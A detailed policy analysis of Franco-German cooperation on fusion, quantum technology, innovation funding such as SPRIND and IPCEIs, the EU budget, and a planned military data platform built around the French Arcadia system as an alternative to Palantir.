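France hosts the largest fusion project in the world, ITER, a tokamak under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in Provence. ITER is a joint project of China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and Germany already helps pay for it through the EU budget. Its designers want the plasma to release ten times the heat put into it, but ITER will not generate electricity. Under the schedule its management presented in 2024, experiments with deuterium and tritium begin in 2039.

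The CEA, the French atomic energy commission, runs a smaller tokamak nearby called WEST, which kept a plasma going for more than 22 minutes in February 2025. The CEA also has the Laser Mégajoule, a very powerful laser near Bordeaux. France built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which probably makes open cooperation harder in laser fusion than in magnetic fusion.

Germany has the most advanced stellarator, Wendelstein 7-X in Greifswald, and several fusion start-ups. Marvel Fusion and Focused Energy are working on laser fusion, while Proxima Fusion (2026) wants to connect the first commercial stellarator to the grid. In February, Proxima signed a memorandum of understanding with Bavaria, the energy company RWE and the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. The partners plan to start with Alpha, a demonstration machine near Munich that should in the 2030s produce more energy than its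 plasma consumes.

Public authorities in Germany have organised around the same goal. The partners in a German fusion alliance agreed in October 2025 on a common mission to research, build and operate commercial reactors, according to key points published by the Hessian Ministry of Science (2025). They are prepared to spend more public money on it, but only as far as available posts and funds allow. The federal government's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* announced an action plan as the next step towards a fusion power station in Germany.

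French and German expertise complement each other quite well. French engineers know how to build and license a very large nuclear site, and German researchers know how to design a stellarator. But German research minister Bär wants the world's first fusion power plant to be in Germany. Cooperation is easy in plasma physics but gets harder once companies hold patents on the magnets. The two ministers will need rules on who may use the results of joint work, and they have not published any.

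### The nuclear IPCEI and the €2.4 billion

On 18 May 2026, two months before Brühl, Germany's economics and research ministries announced the country's decision to join an IPCEI, a jointly subsidised European project, on innovative nuclear technologies. Bayern Innovativ's *Federal government promotes European fusion technology* (2026) reports that the ministries want to bring research institutes, start-ups, smaller firms and industry together along the main value chains. (Its English version calls the project "Innovative Core Technologies" because the German *Kern* means both core and nucleus.) A fusion value chain includes superconducting magnets, lasers, heat-resistant materials and equipment for handling tritium, most of which suppliers can develop long before anyone has a working power station.

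The partners hope to launch projects in 2027 if the Commission approves, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany joins EU's nuclear fusion push as Europe looks to energy security*. At Brühl the two governments listed "nuclear technologies/fusion" among the fields where they had already stepped up their cooperation through IPCEIs. The Commission has not yet given its approval, so that cooperation can only have been preparation.

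The €2.4 billion cited in reports of the German decision is German funding, not the budget of the IPCEI or a Franco-German fund. *Germany promotes fusion technology* (2026) mentions it directly after Germany's participation in the IPCEI, which makes the two easy to confuse, and says that the funding is for "this legislative period alone". Clean Energy Wire gives a similar figure, more than €2 billion until 2029, and describes it as the federal government's pledge for fusion research and pilot projects under the High-Tech Agenda and the fusion action plan. Germany's share of the IPCEI would presumably come out of this sum, but the amount is not known.

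Spread over four years, €2.4 billion is about €600 million a year. No comparable French figure appears in the Brühl conclusions.

### The dispute over nuclear fission

Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear fission and plans new reactors. The German government therefore stressed in May that its part in the IPCEI covers only fusion, which suggests that the project as a whole does not exclude fission. The phrase "nuclear technologies/fusion" in the Brühl conclusions seems to accommodate both positions, since France can read it as covering fission and fusion, while Germany can point to the word "fusion".

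This arrangement is workable because each state in an IPCEI subsidises its own participants. German money can go to a magnet manufacturer in Bavaria while French money goes to a developer of small fission reactors, and neither parliament has to approve the other's choice. A common fund would be much harder, because Germany would want to know that none of its contribution went to fission. The two governments would also have to agree on how to classify work that is useful for both fusion and fission, such as developing materials that withstand neutrons.

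The dispute has eased. Merz ruled out restarting the three closed stations, saying this was no longer technically feasible, but he supports German participation in European research on small modular fission reactors. At Toulon the governments had written only that they "could" make joint proposals on treating low-carbon energy sources equally. At Brühl they agreed to a regular dialogue on the EU's energy framework for 2040, with "non-discrimination among all net-zero and low-carbon energy technologies" as one of its aims.

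That principle matters more for fission than for fusion in the 2030s. France could use it to claim European support for new reactors on the same terms as for wind farms. Fusion is a nuclear technology that both governments can support in public without committing to anything on fission.

### Is 2045 realistic?

In March, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering judged that the country could build the first fusion reactor by 2045 only with massive investment and much faster work. Economics minister Katherina Reiche said in May that fusion is "not a topic for the distant future", but Clean Energy Wire notes that even many supporters expect commercial use to be decades away. Germany wants to be climate-neutral by 2045 and the EU by 2050, so neither can count on fusion to meet its target.

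If ITER's experiments with deuterium and tritium start in 2039, as scheduled, the builders of a German power station for 2045 will have to settle most of their design before they have the results. Start-ups such as Proxima hope to learn what they need from their own, smaller machines. They would also have to do two things that no experiment has yet done at full scale: build walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and make the reactor produce its own tritium from lithium, because hardly any tritium exists in nature.

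The case for paying anyway is that Europe will still need electricity after 2050, and countries without suppliers and trained engineers by then would have to buy the technology abroad. This is a stronger argument for steady research and a supply industry, which an IPCEI can support, than for promising a power station by a particular year. Fusion could lose the political support it depends on if a promised date is missed.

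### Quantum computing, communication and sensing

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons or particles of light. European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026) divides them into technologies that process information, transmit data or measure physical quantities.

An ordinary computer works with bits that are either 0 or 1. The qubits in a quantum computer can be in a combination of both, and a well-designed program makes the wrong answers cancel each other out. This helps with certain problems, such as simulating molecules or finding the prime factors of very large numbers, but not with most everyday computing. Qubits are fragile, so engineers have to combine many of them to get one reliable qubit. They call a machine that can do this "fault-tolerant".

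In quantum communication, two parties exchange an encryption key with particles of light. An eavesdropper has to measure the particles, which changes them, so the two parties can detect the eavesdropping. Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of atoms to detect tiny differences in gravity, magnetic fields or time, which could allow a submarine or aircraft to navigate without satellites.

Quantum sensors have found their first uses, although most are not yet mature, according to *Tech-Souveränität*, a collection of expert statements from the Science Media Center Germany (Kettemann, Gasser et al., 2026). Quantum computers and quantum communication are still mainly research topics with hypothetical applications. The most worrying application is code-breaking, because much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An attacker can store encrypted messages now and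 read them once a quantum computer can decrypt them. Post-quantum cryptography, which means encryption methods that run on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum ones, is therefore needed well before such a computer exists.

### The Franco-German industry dialogue

Companies and research institutes carry out much of the bilateral cooperation on quantum technology. They first met behind closed doors at the French embassy in Berlin in November 2024. On 23 September 2025, a few weeks after the Toulon meeting, more than 60 people met in Paris and nearby Massy. Start-ups such as Alice & Bob, Pasqal and Quandela were introduced to possible customers, including BMW, Bosch, Deutsche Bahn and the French bank Crédit Agricole.

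The Franco-German Dialogue of Quantum Technology Players published *Building Today the Quantum Future of Europe For and With the Industry* (2025) at the Berlin summit that November. Most of its ten topics are uncontroversial. The participants want practical uses for industry, neutral tests of competing machines and "honest timelines", since exaggerated promises could lead to a backlash. They also suggest a single entry point for companies seeking cross-border funding, and ask both governments to support the dialogue with staff and money.

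The participants also made a bolder suggestion, that Europe may have to create champions by concentrating its money on a few companies instead of spreading it across the whole field. This makes economic sense if a fault-tolerant quantum computer costs more than any start-up can raise at home. It is politically awkward, though, because France and Germany each have their own candidates and would have to agree on which companies to leave out.

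Participants also made individual commitments for the following 24 months, some of which are easy to check. The French cloud company OVHcloud promised a platform with seven quantum computers for French and German users before 2027. Thales and Fraunhofer offered to set up a working group to link the two countries' performance tests. Other commitments are vaguer, such as Bosch's promise to contact French and German companies about possible cooperation.

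On 12 May 2026, eight organisations signed a joint declaration of intent in Paris, at a reception given by the German ambassador. CEA's *French and German partners strengthen cooperation on quantum technologies* (2026) lists the signatories as the CEA, Fraunhofer, the French research organisations CNRS and Inria, the start-up Quandela, the network Le Lab Quantique, the European Champions Alliance and QUTAC, a consortium of large German companies interested in using quantum computers. They agreed to work on industrial uses, benchmarking, ways to bring quantum technology into use, dialogue with policymakers and investors, and publicising success stories.

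All four objectives come from the 2025 list, and they are the inexpensive ones. Funding, champions and common intellectual property rules are missing, presumably because the signatories cannot settle them without the governments. The CEA's announcement includes no budget either.

### The position paper and its seven priorities

In the common position on the EU Quantum Act that ministers signed at Brühl, the two governments ask for a law with seven priorities, according to Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany*. Four of them are known:

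- public procurement
- financing
- governance
- international cooperation

The public summaries of the paper omit the other three. The German research ministry's release mentions a complete industrial value chain in Europe, so one of them may concern supply chains, but this is a guess. Tar and Newman add that the governments want a coordinated industrial strategy. The governments warned the Commission that Europe could lose its competitive edge without stronger governance, dedicated funding and more attention to technological sovereignty.

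The emphasis on money and customers reflects what European quantum companies struggle to get. European governments have announced €8.6 billion in public funding for quantum technology, compared with €5.3 billion in the United States, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026). But American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion from private investors in 2025, while those in the EU raised only €1.1 billion. Europe has around a third of the world's quantum companies, which can get research grants fairly easily but find it much harder to raise the capital for a factory or win a first large order.

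The Dutch government had circulated its own wishes three months earlier in The Netherlands' *Priorities for an Ambitious EU Quantum Act* (2026), a non-paper with eleven priorities. Industry associations had responded to the Commission's consultation in late 2025, among them the German digital association in Bitkom's *EU Quantum Act* and the European one, DigitalEurope (2025). All of them covered much of the same ground as France and Germany:

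| Franco-German priority | Dutch government | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | State as first customer; purchasing measures only if justified and limited in scope and time | Bitkom: use public orders to shape the market |
| Financing | Align national and EU funds; closer work with the European Investment Bank Group | Bitkom: targeted investment in growing companies |
| Governance | A separate framework for quantum technology, with executive power | Bitkom: a new EU body for quantum alone; DigitalEurope: a single body and a coordination board |
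| International cooperation | Common standards and mutual market access with like-minded countries | Bitkom: balanced protection of technology |

The Dutch government was the most cautious about protection. It wants security measures only against clearly defined risks to national security, and purchasing rules that respect the EU's international commitments. One of its three objectives is "indispensability", which means controlling steps in the global supply chain that others cannot do without, and this requires the country to keep selling abroad. It also wants adequate support for quantum communication, sensing and simulation alongside computing, which had been the focus of the Toulon agenda.

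Allied for Startups, a lobby group, went further and argued that Europe will earn its sovereignty through growth and global competitiveness, not protection or coordination. The industry paper *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act* calls for continuing the Franco-German dialogue and the existing cooperation between France, Germany and the Netherlands. The three-way cooperation could be useful now because the Dutch are the most likely of the three to resist a strict preference for European suppliers.

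### The Commission's proposal

In October 2025 the Commission still planned to present the Quantum Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation*. The Act's delay helped France and Germany, whose quantum paper was ready four months before the Commission's proposal. Their paper on digital sovereignty had appeared two weeks after the proposals it was supposed to influence.

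According to the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, the law would have three pillars: research, bringing the technology into use, and the security of systems and supplies. A Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would align EU and national programmes. Stanciuc reports that it would fund "grand challenges" on unsolved engineering problems and shared facilities for testing and communication. Companies could get help from a few innovation hubs and at least one acceleration centre in every member state. The Commission could name market-ready projects "strategic", making it easier for them to get EU money for production.

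**Procurement.** Stanciuc describes a rule under which public bodies could buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies or from partners that the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. The rule would extend to subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come from EU-controlled suppliers. Kettemann and colleagues describe the restriction as narrower, applying to selected strategic infrastructure and industrial projects, with an exception for outsiders that meet strict conditions. The difference matters to a university that wants to buy an American machine, and the negotiators will have to clarify the scope.

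On either reading, the Commission has moved closer to the French idea of European preference than to the German idea of an anchor customer. The opening for approved partners resembles the "trusted international partner" in the two governments' definition of digital sovereignty. But unlike a test of ownership, that definition let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The European subsidiary of an American group would fail an ownership test even if it did all its research and production in Munich.

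The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's public supercomputers, would run the initiative, while the Chips Joint Undertaking would remain responsible for quantum chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026). Bitkom and the Dutch government had wanted a new body made for quantum technology, and DigitalEurope had accepted EuroHPC only as an interim solution. EuroHPC already has staff and experience of buying quantum computers, but sensors and communication networks are further from its usual work. The CEA had asked in its *Quantum Act* (2025) for a structure that keeps the quantum community coherent, which is harder when the work is divided between two bodies.

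The acceleration centres are another compromise. Putting one in every member state makes the law attractive to all 27 governments, whose votes the Commission needs, but spreads money and experts thinly. The Franco-German industry dialogue and DigitalEurope had both warned against such fragmentation.

**Financing.** France and Germany had asked for dedicated funding. The proposal, however, allocates no fixed budget and leaves the amount to the negotiations on the EU's next long-term budget, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The Commission also prepared a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies working on quantum and other strategic technologies. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen named €50 billion as the initial target, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The Commission still has to set up the fund with the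 European Investment Bank, the member states and private investors.

Apart from the approved partners, the Commission seems to have offered less on international cooperation. Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, regretted that it had not set out a European vision for the responsible use of quantum technology, although the OECD and others had already provided principles to build on. He argued that technological sovereignty also includes helping to write the rules. The draft also has little on standards or forbidden uses. This is defensible for a technology with few applications, but legislators may not have much time because of military sensors.

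All four known Franco-German priorities therefore appear in the proposal in some form, but the joint paper more likely strengthened ideas the Commission already had than introduced them. In its call for evidence of October 2025, nine months before Brühl, the Commission had suggested coordinated EU procurement, priority for European quantum products and a role for EuroHPC. The one demand that would require substantial funding is still open.

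### Reactions and the argument over the budget

Researchers and companies gave their first public reactions at a conference in Dublin on 30 November, where a Commission official called the proposed Quantum Act Europe's "one big shot". Stanciuc (2026), in *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*, reported that most speakers supported it but worried about components. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation pointed out that nobody in Europe produces several of the materials quantum devices need. She found the EU's borders "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still relies on. Cécile Perrault of the industry group QuIC called the proposal "great" but criticised the restrictions on critical components.

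Their objection is mainly about timing. If the EU restricts foreign parts before European ones exist, start-ups will have to wait or build worse machines, and public buyers will get less for their money. But European suppliers may not get enough orders to start production without any restriction. A sensible compromise would be to restrict each part once at least one European supplier can deliver it. France and Germany could propose this in the Council, since both have companies that would benefit from the restriction as suppliers and others that would suffer from it as buyers.

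The ownership test could also conflict with the aim of attracting capital. A start-up that cannot raise enough in Europe may accept an American majority owner and then lose its European public customers. The equity fund should reduce that risk, but only if it has money before the purchasing rules apply.

Parliament and the Council must both approve the law. France and Germany can support their request for dedicated funding in the separate negotiations on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. At Brühl they said they wanted to conclude those negotiations in 2026, but in the same paragraph they demanded that the budget should "stabilize national contributions". If member states do not pay more, extra money for quantum technology has to come from new EU revenue or from other programmes, and the two governments have not said which programmes they would cut.

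## Funding instruments: innovation agencies, joint subsidies and venture finance

France and Germany named no sum for AI, space, fusion or quantum technology in either set of conclusions of 17 July 2026. Such texts normally name none because a government cannot promise money that its parliament has not approved. The money has to come instead from public innovation agencies, national subsidies under EU supervision, private investors or the EU's next long-term budget.

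### The task force on breakthrough innovation

At Toulon the two governments set up a task force on breakthrough innovation, meaning technology that is many times better than what exists or creates a new market. Its chairs were Nicolas Dufourcq, head of the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and Rafael Laguna de la Vera, head of SPRIND. Members also included the economist Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, and Fidji Simo of OpenAI. In its report of 18 June 2026, the Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation (2026) recommended that a French counterpart to SPRIND start work "within months, not years".

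The model is DARPA, the research agency that the US defence department founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA hires about 100 programme managers for three to five years each. A manager sets a technical goal, funds several teams that compete to reach it, and can stop a project without committee approval. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive 240 kilometres by itself. Every entrant failed, but a year later five vehicles finished the course, and a further contest in 2007 led to Google's self-driving cars. In those years the US transport department spent more on intelligent vehicles through ordinary grants and got modest safety improvements. The task force's comparison flatters DARPA because it uses one of the agency's most famous successes, but it shows why competition and tolerance of failure can matter more than the size of the budget.

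France already spends heavily on innovation, mainly through France 2030, a €54 billion programme that began in 2021. The task force therefore described the problem as "an institutional gap, not a funding gap". Small companies struggle with complicated calls for proposals and may stop applying. Committees that seek expert consensus tend to underrate the newest fields, which have few experts.

The chairs were hardly neutral, since Laguna's agency was the model and Bpifrance would work closely with the new body. But an independent evaluation of SPRIND, completed in December 2024, supports them. The evaluators praised the agency's speed and found that its projects often attracted further investment. This is good evidence that SPRIND works well as a funder, but weaker evidence that it produces breakthroughs, which may take longer than the few years it has existed.

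### How a SPRIND challenge works

SPRIND is a limited company owned entirely by the German state. It has about 170 employees and manages more than €300 million a year. The "Freedom Act" of December 2023 has allowed it to decide more independently and use the financing methods of private investors. Only investments of more than €10 million go to its supervisory board for approval.

Anyone can send SPRIND a proposal at any time and expect a first answer in about twelve weeks. For a challenge, SPRIND chooses the problem and sets a precise goal, but lets applicants choose the technology. Teams from all over Europe usually have six to eight weeks to apply. SPRIND's experts make a first selection, and the best teams present their ideas to an independent jury. The selection takes two weeks on average, and the winners get their contracts immediately. SPRIND can move this fast because, in legal terms,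 it is buying research from competing suppliers. This procedure, called pre-commercial procurement, involves much less paperwork than a normal grant.

The teams then work through two or three stages, each lasting several months to a year. After each stage, the jury decides which teams continue.

Teams keep their intellectual property. SPRIND takes a limited licence that it cannot exploit commercially, and it gains the right to use the technology if the company moves out of Europe. That right protects the public against relocation, but apparently not against an American investor who buys the company and keeps it in Europe.

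### Next Frontier AI

SPRIND's largest challenge so far is Next Frontier AI, a €125 million competition to build new European AI laboratories. It is a German programme, which SPRIND launched in Copenhagen on 3 December 2025 (SPRIND, *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI*, 2025). It did not result from the Franco-German council, although SPRIND announced the ten selected teams on 17 July 2026, the day of the Brühl meeting (SPRIND, 2026).

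Three of the ten teams come from Germany, two each from France, Britain and Switzerland, and one from Italy. To qualify, a team had to present an approach that promises at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. Next Frontier AI (2026) names eight of the teams, including UMA, Paradigma and Weight Space Labs. Several teams are working on AI for robots and other machines, and one is training a model on the internal parameters of other neural networks instead of text or images.

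A team can receive up to €26.5 million. Paying that to all ten would cost €265 million, more than twice the budget, but most teams will drop out before the expensive stages:

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, until autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |
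| All stages | | €26.5 million | €124.5 million |

A team receives at most €3 million if it leaves after the first stage and at most €11 million if it leaves after the second. SPRIND takes no shares in return. The method is economical because SPRIND funds ten ideas while they are cheap to test and saves more than a third of the money for the three that seem to work. But the jury must decide after about seven months, which may be too soon for an unusual approach to show results.

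The sums are tiny by American standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend as much as the entire budget of SPRIND's competition in less than two hours.

SPRIND calls its money a "launchpad" and wants to help each winner raise €1 billion from public and private investors in 2028. That is nearly 38 times what the winner will have received from SPRIND, and nobody has promised to provide it. SPRIND points out that European AI companies have already raised such amounts, including more than $1 billion by AMI Labs in Paris and $1.1 billion by Ineffable Intelligence in London. But their founders, Yann LeCun and David Silver, were among the best-known AI researchers in the world, while the teams in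 the competition will have to persuade investors with results.

### The French agency and the joint challenges

The roadmap that Bär and Lescure signed at Brühl is meant to lead to challenges that SPRIND and the new French agency run jointly. The English conclusions call this agency "upcoming", while the German version (German Federal Government, 2026) uses the more definite phrase *im Aufbau befindlich*, "being set up".

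Times Higher Education's *French innovation funder edges closer after ministerial backing* (2026) reported on 18 June that Lescure and other senior ministers supported creating the agency but that France had not officially announced it. No name, budget, director or opening date appears to have become public by early December, almost six months after the task force asked for the agency to start within months.

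The task force could not agree on whether the agency needs its own law. A law would protect it better from ministers and budget officials, but an agency under existing law could start sooner. SPRIND started without such a law and had to wait four years for the Freedom Act, so the task force wants France to settle the agency's independence at the beginning. The task force also left open whether the director should answer to a supervisory board, as in Germany, or have a direct line to a senior politician, as at DARPA.

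In proportion to the size of its economy, France would need to spend about €200 million a year to match SPRIND and a little over €400 million to match DARPA, which has about €4 billion. A programme the size of France 2030 could cover either sum, and Times Higher Education describes the agency as part of that programme. But the task force wanted the agency to complement France 2030 and its successor. An agency funded from an existing programme must compete with that programme's other projects for money.

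Joint challenges would be fairly simple to organise. The task force recommends a shared jury, funding for the best teams from anywhere in Europe, and the same rule that inventors keep their patents. It advises against a standing Franco-German committee, which would slow decisions, and against building a joint structure before the French agency works.

The harder part is political, because without national quotas French taxpayers might end up paying mostly for German teams, or the other way round. SPRIND has already accepted this risk, since seven of its ten AI teams are from outside Germany, four of them from outside the EU. A French minister who has just secured money for a new agency may find it harder to defend spending it on foreign teams.

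No Franco-German challenge appears to have started, but SPRIND has already launched joint challenges with agencies in other countries. It signed a memorandum with the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova in mid-2025, and the two opened a challenge on defence against drones around the end of that year. In September 2026 SPRIND and NADI, the Dutch innovation agency, launched a €40 million challenge to use AI to shorten chip development from years to weeks, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND and NADI launch €40M challenge to reinvent European chip design* (2026). Three months earlier, Dufourcq had written that the Netherlands was still setting up its agency, which suggests that a new agency can run a joint challenge very soon after it is created.

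France and Germany have a temporary substitute. Bpifrance and SPRIND signed a memorandum in October 2025 and planned to build "bridges" between their main AI programmes during 2026, according to SPRIND. Bpifrance could, for example, invest in a French team that leaves Next Frontier AI after the first stage. It is unclear whether the two have agreed on anything so specific.

### How an IPCEI works

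Challenges suit small teams with unproven ideas. The two governments rely on the IPCEI procedure for factories and large industrial projects. At Brühl, the Franco-German Ministerial Council named three fields for it: industrial AI, advanced semiconductors and nuclear technologies, including fusion.

EU law generally forbids subsidies that favour particular companies and distort competition and trade between member states. It makes an exception for Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs), which are important to Europe as a whole and which companies would not carry out without public money. At least four member states normally have to take part, so France and Germany would usually need at least two partners.

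A company applies to its own government. Each ministry invites proposals and selects the projects it is willing to pay for, and the companies then look for partners in the other participating countries. Once the projects fit together, the governments submit them to the European Commission, which checks several things:

- The work must go clearly beyond the current state of the art. States may pay for research and for the first industrial use of a technology, but not for ordinary mass production.
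- Other companies and countries must benefit too, for example because the participants share results or open their test facilities.
- The company must contribute a substantial amount of its own money.
- The subsidy must not exceed the funding gap, the loss the company would otherwise expect to make.

If a project costs €100 million and is expected to earn €70 million in today's money, for example, the gap is €30 million, and the state may pay no more than that. For large subsidies, the Commission usually requires the company to return part of the money if the project is more profitable than expected.

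The Commission's approval only permits the subsidies. Each state still has to pay its own companies, which favours companies in states with money to spend. France has a large budget deficit and may struggle to match German subsidies in all three fields.

The procedure is also slow. The Commission has two months for a first decision once an application is complete, but choosing projects, finding partners and answering the Commission's questions beforehand take up most of the time. For the second IPCEI on microelectronics, Germany invited proposals in early 2021, and the Commission approved the project in June 2023, allowing 14 states to spend up to €8.1 billion.

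At that pace, the AI project, whose contents were still undecided in April 2026, would not get approval until 2028. The partners in the nuclear project hope to start in 2027, which would be quick.

### The scale-up financing network

Europe's shortage of private capital is worst when a young company has a working product and needs tens or hundreds of millions of euros to build a factory or expand abroad. According to the task force, private investment in "deep tech", which includes quantum technology and AI infrastructure, was $151 billion in the United States in 2025 and $20 billion in Europe. American companies closed 147 funding rounds of more than $250 million, while European companies closed 25.

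The task force doubts that more public money alone would close this gap. Investors take large risks only on companies that can grow very large, but European start-ups face different customers, rules and purchasing procedures in each country.

At Brühl, the two governments confirmed the launch of a Franco-German network for scale-up financing, which other member states can join gradually. The network follows a report by Christian Noyer, a former governor of the French central bank, and Jörg Kukies, a former German finance minister, and a ministerial roadmap of January 2026. The roadmap is probably the set of proposals that the two finance ministers presented on 19 January, described in Agence Europe's *Lars Klingbeil and Roland Lescure put forward Franco-German measures*.

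The governments did not say who belongs to the network, how much money it has or whether it will invest. The name suggests a forum for investors and public banks, not a fund. Such a forum could be useful because both countries already have programmes that encourage insurers and other large investors to put money into technology companies. The French one, the Tibi initiative, entered its third phase in June with €13 billion of additional private investment, according to Journal du Net's *Le ministre de l'Economie Roland Lescure annonce une mobilisation record* (2026). Under Germany's WIN initiative of 2024, companies and financial institutions promised €12 billion by 2030. If the network persuaded insurers in each country to invest in the other's funds, it could support larger funding rounds without new public money.

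The two governments also wanted EU laws that would make cross-border investment easier. One would create "EU Inc.", a type of company with the same rules in every member state, so that a French investor could invest in such a company in Germany without having to study German company law. A separate package would integrate capital markets and their supervision more closely. They wanted the EU to adopt the EU Inc. law and agree on the capital markets package by the end of 2026.

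### The EU budget for 2028 to 2034

The EU budget could provide far more than any Franco-German programme. In July 2025 the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion for the seven years from 2028, including €409 billion for a competitiveness fund and the EU's research programme. This money could pay for parts of IRIS², quantum technology and AI infrastructure. But any one of the 27 member states can block the budget, and the European Parliament must also consent to it.

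At Brühl, France and Germany asked for a simpler EU budget with less bureaucracy and for stable national contributions. They also promised to work towards agreement on the overall amount and on "new own resources", revenues that go to the EU, such as part of the income from carbon pricing. They gave no figure for the overall amount, probably because they do not agree on one. Germany, the largest contributor, had rejected the Commission's proposed increase within hours of its publication.

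Stable contributions would leave little room for new technology programmes, because from 2028 the EU also has to repay its pandemic debt, which the Commission expects to cost about €24 billion a year. Without new revenues, paying for satellites and quantum computers would mean cutting farm subsidies or regional aid, both of which have strong defenders.

The two governments wanted a deal in 2026. There was none when the Commission proposed the Quantum Act on 25 November, and none appears to have followed by 5 December. EU leaders usually meet once more before Christmas, so a deal in 2026 is still possible but would have to come quickly.

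A delay would affect the technology programmes, because the EU can adopt the detailed laws for each programme only once it knows the budget. The leaders reached their deal on the current budget in July 2020, five months before the period began, and the new research programme did not get its legal basis until the following spring. An agreement in early 2027 would leave more time, but France elects a new president that April, and a French government in mid-campaign will find it difficult to accept higher payments or lower farm subsidies.

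## The military data platform: the pledge of July and the dispute that followed

The plan for a shared military data platform takes up one sentence in the conclusions of the Nörvenich meeting, whose main subject was nuclear deterrence. Like the civilian projects, it had no funding attached. Journalists nevertheless reported it as a promise to build a European rival to Palantir, the American company whose software NATO uses to combine battlefield data. Seven weeks later, Politico reported on internal notes in which German officials showed distrust of Arcadia, the French system named in the conclusions.

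### What the two states agreed to examine

The Franco-German Defence and Security Council wrote that France and Germany "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone". They will consider data-centric security, artificial intelligence and cloud solutions from both countries, such as Arcadia and "comparable German solutions". The council did not name a German product, a lead ministry or a date.

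Data-centric security protects each piece of information separately, which two states need if they want to share a system but keep some secrets from each other. In an older type of network, someone who gets past the outer defences can often read much of what is inside. If every report carries its own label and encryption, a French and a German officer can use the same network and see different reports.

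The German defence ministry (BMVg) was more specific, announcing on the day of the meeting that the two countries were examining an AI-supported European platform for data analysis, which would merge information from systems such as drones, satellites and radars. A "backbone" could be much less than that, such as common storage, security rules and connections, with each army running its own programs on top. A data analysis platform is the program that officers use, and the later dispute was about whose program that should be.

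The conclusions are unsigned, and the council mentioned Arcadia only as an example. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* called the conclusions a signed joint declaration and described Arcadia as the model and the starting point.

| Wording | Source | What it commits the two states to |
|---|---|---|
| "will examine the development" | Conclusions in English | Finding out whether to develop a backbone |
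| *Aufbau … prüfen* | Conclusions in German | The same; *Aufbau* is closer to "building", but the verb is still "examine" |
| *prüfen … Datenanalyseplattform* | German defence ministry | Examining a more specific product; a press release by one ministry cannot bind France |
| "pledge to build" | TNW's headline | Delivering working software, which neither government promised |

### How such software works

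An army with drones, satellites and radars collects far more data than its staff can read. Defence Matters explains that Palantir's Maven system combines drone footage, satellite images, sensor feeds and intelligence reports, and searches them for patterns and possible targets so that commanders can act more quickly.

Programs of this kind generally start by converting every report into a common format with a time and a position. Image recognition software marks objects such as vehicles in the pictures. The program then works out which reports concern the same object. Suppose a radar detects something moving on a road, and two minutes later a drone films a lorry 800 metres further on. That would mean a speed of 24 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for a lorry, so the program may show one vehicle on the map instead of two. It can then suggest which unit is close enough to respond, and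 an officer decides.

Errors can happen at every step. The program might merge two vehicles into one or mistake an ambulance for an army lorry, and an officer who sees only the finished map may not notice. This is a reason to want control over the software even if nobody ever threatens to switch it off. An army that can inspect the models and the data behind them has a better chance of finding why the map was wrong.

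NATO bought the Maven Smart System in 2025 for targeting, situational awareness and operational planning. Ukraine also uses it widely, and the Pentagon has adopted it as its core military software and used it in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

NATO members are free to choose systems other than Maven, according to Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for the alliance's military headquarters (Developments Today's *France Unveils Arcadia*). But an army that avoids Maven at home still encounters it in the alliance. Harici's *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns* reports that Germany uses intelligence NATO produces with Maven. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing opposition party LFI complained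 that France depends on Palantir both through Maven in NATO and through another Palantir program, Gotham, at its domestic intelligence service. A Franco-German platform could replace American software in the two national armies, but NATO's commands would keep Maven until the alliance decided otherwise.

Two NATO commanders doubt that Europe has anything as good as Palantir. According to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, the Frenchman in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, told Politico in May 2026 that Europe had no alternative. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, was a little more careful, saying in Reuters' November report that he had "yet to find anything" that combined such diverse data as flexibly. Vandier's opinion carries particular weight because it contradicts his own government's policy. But both men were judging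 the products they knew, and Arcadia was still in trials.

### Arcadia and its tests

Arcadia is a command system that uses AI to combine battlefield data into a single picture of the situation. Rommen reported in *NATO drills* that the French companies Mistral AI, Safran and Thales helped develop it with Airbus. Few details of each company's role are public. Safran's contribution comes from Safran.AI, formerly Preligens, which it bought in 2024 for its ability to analyse satellite images and other geographical data. Mistral's language models could summarise reports or let an officer question the system in ordinary French.

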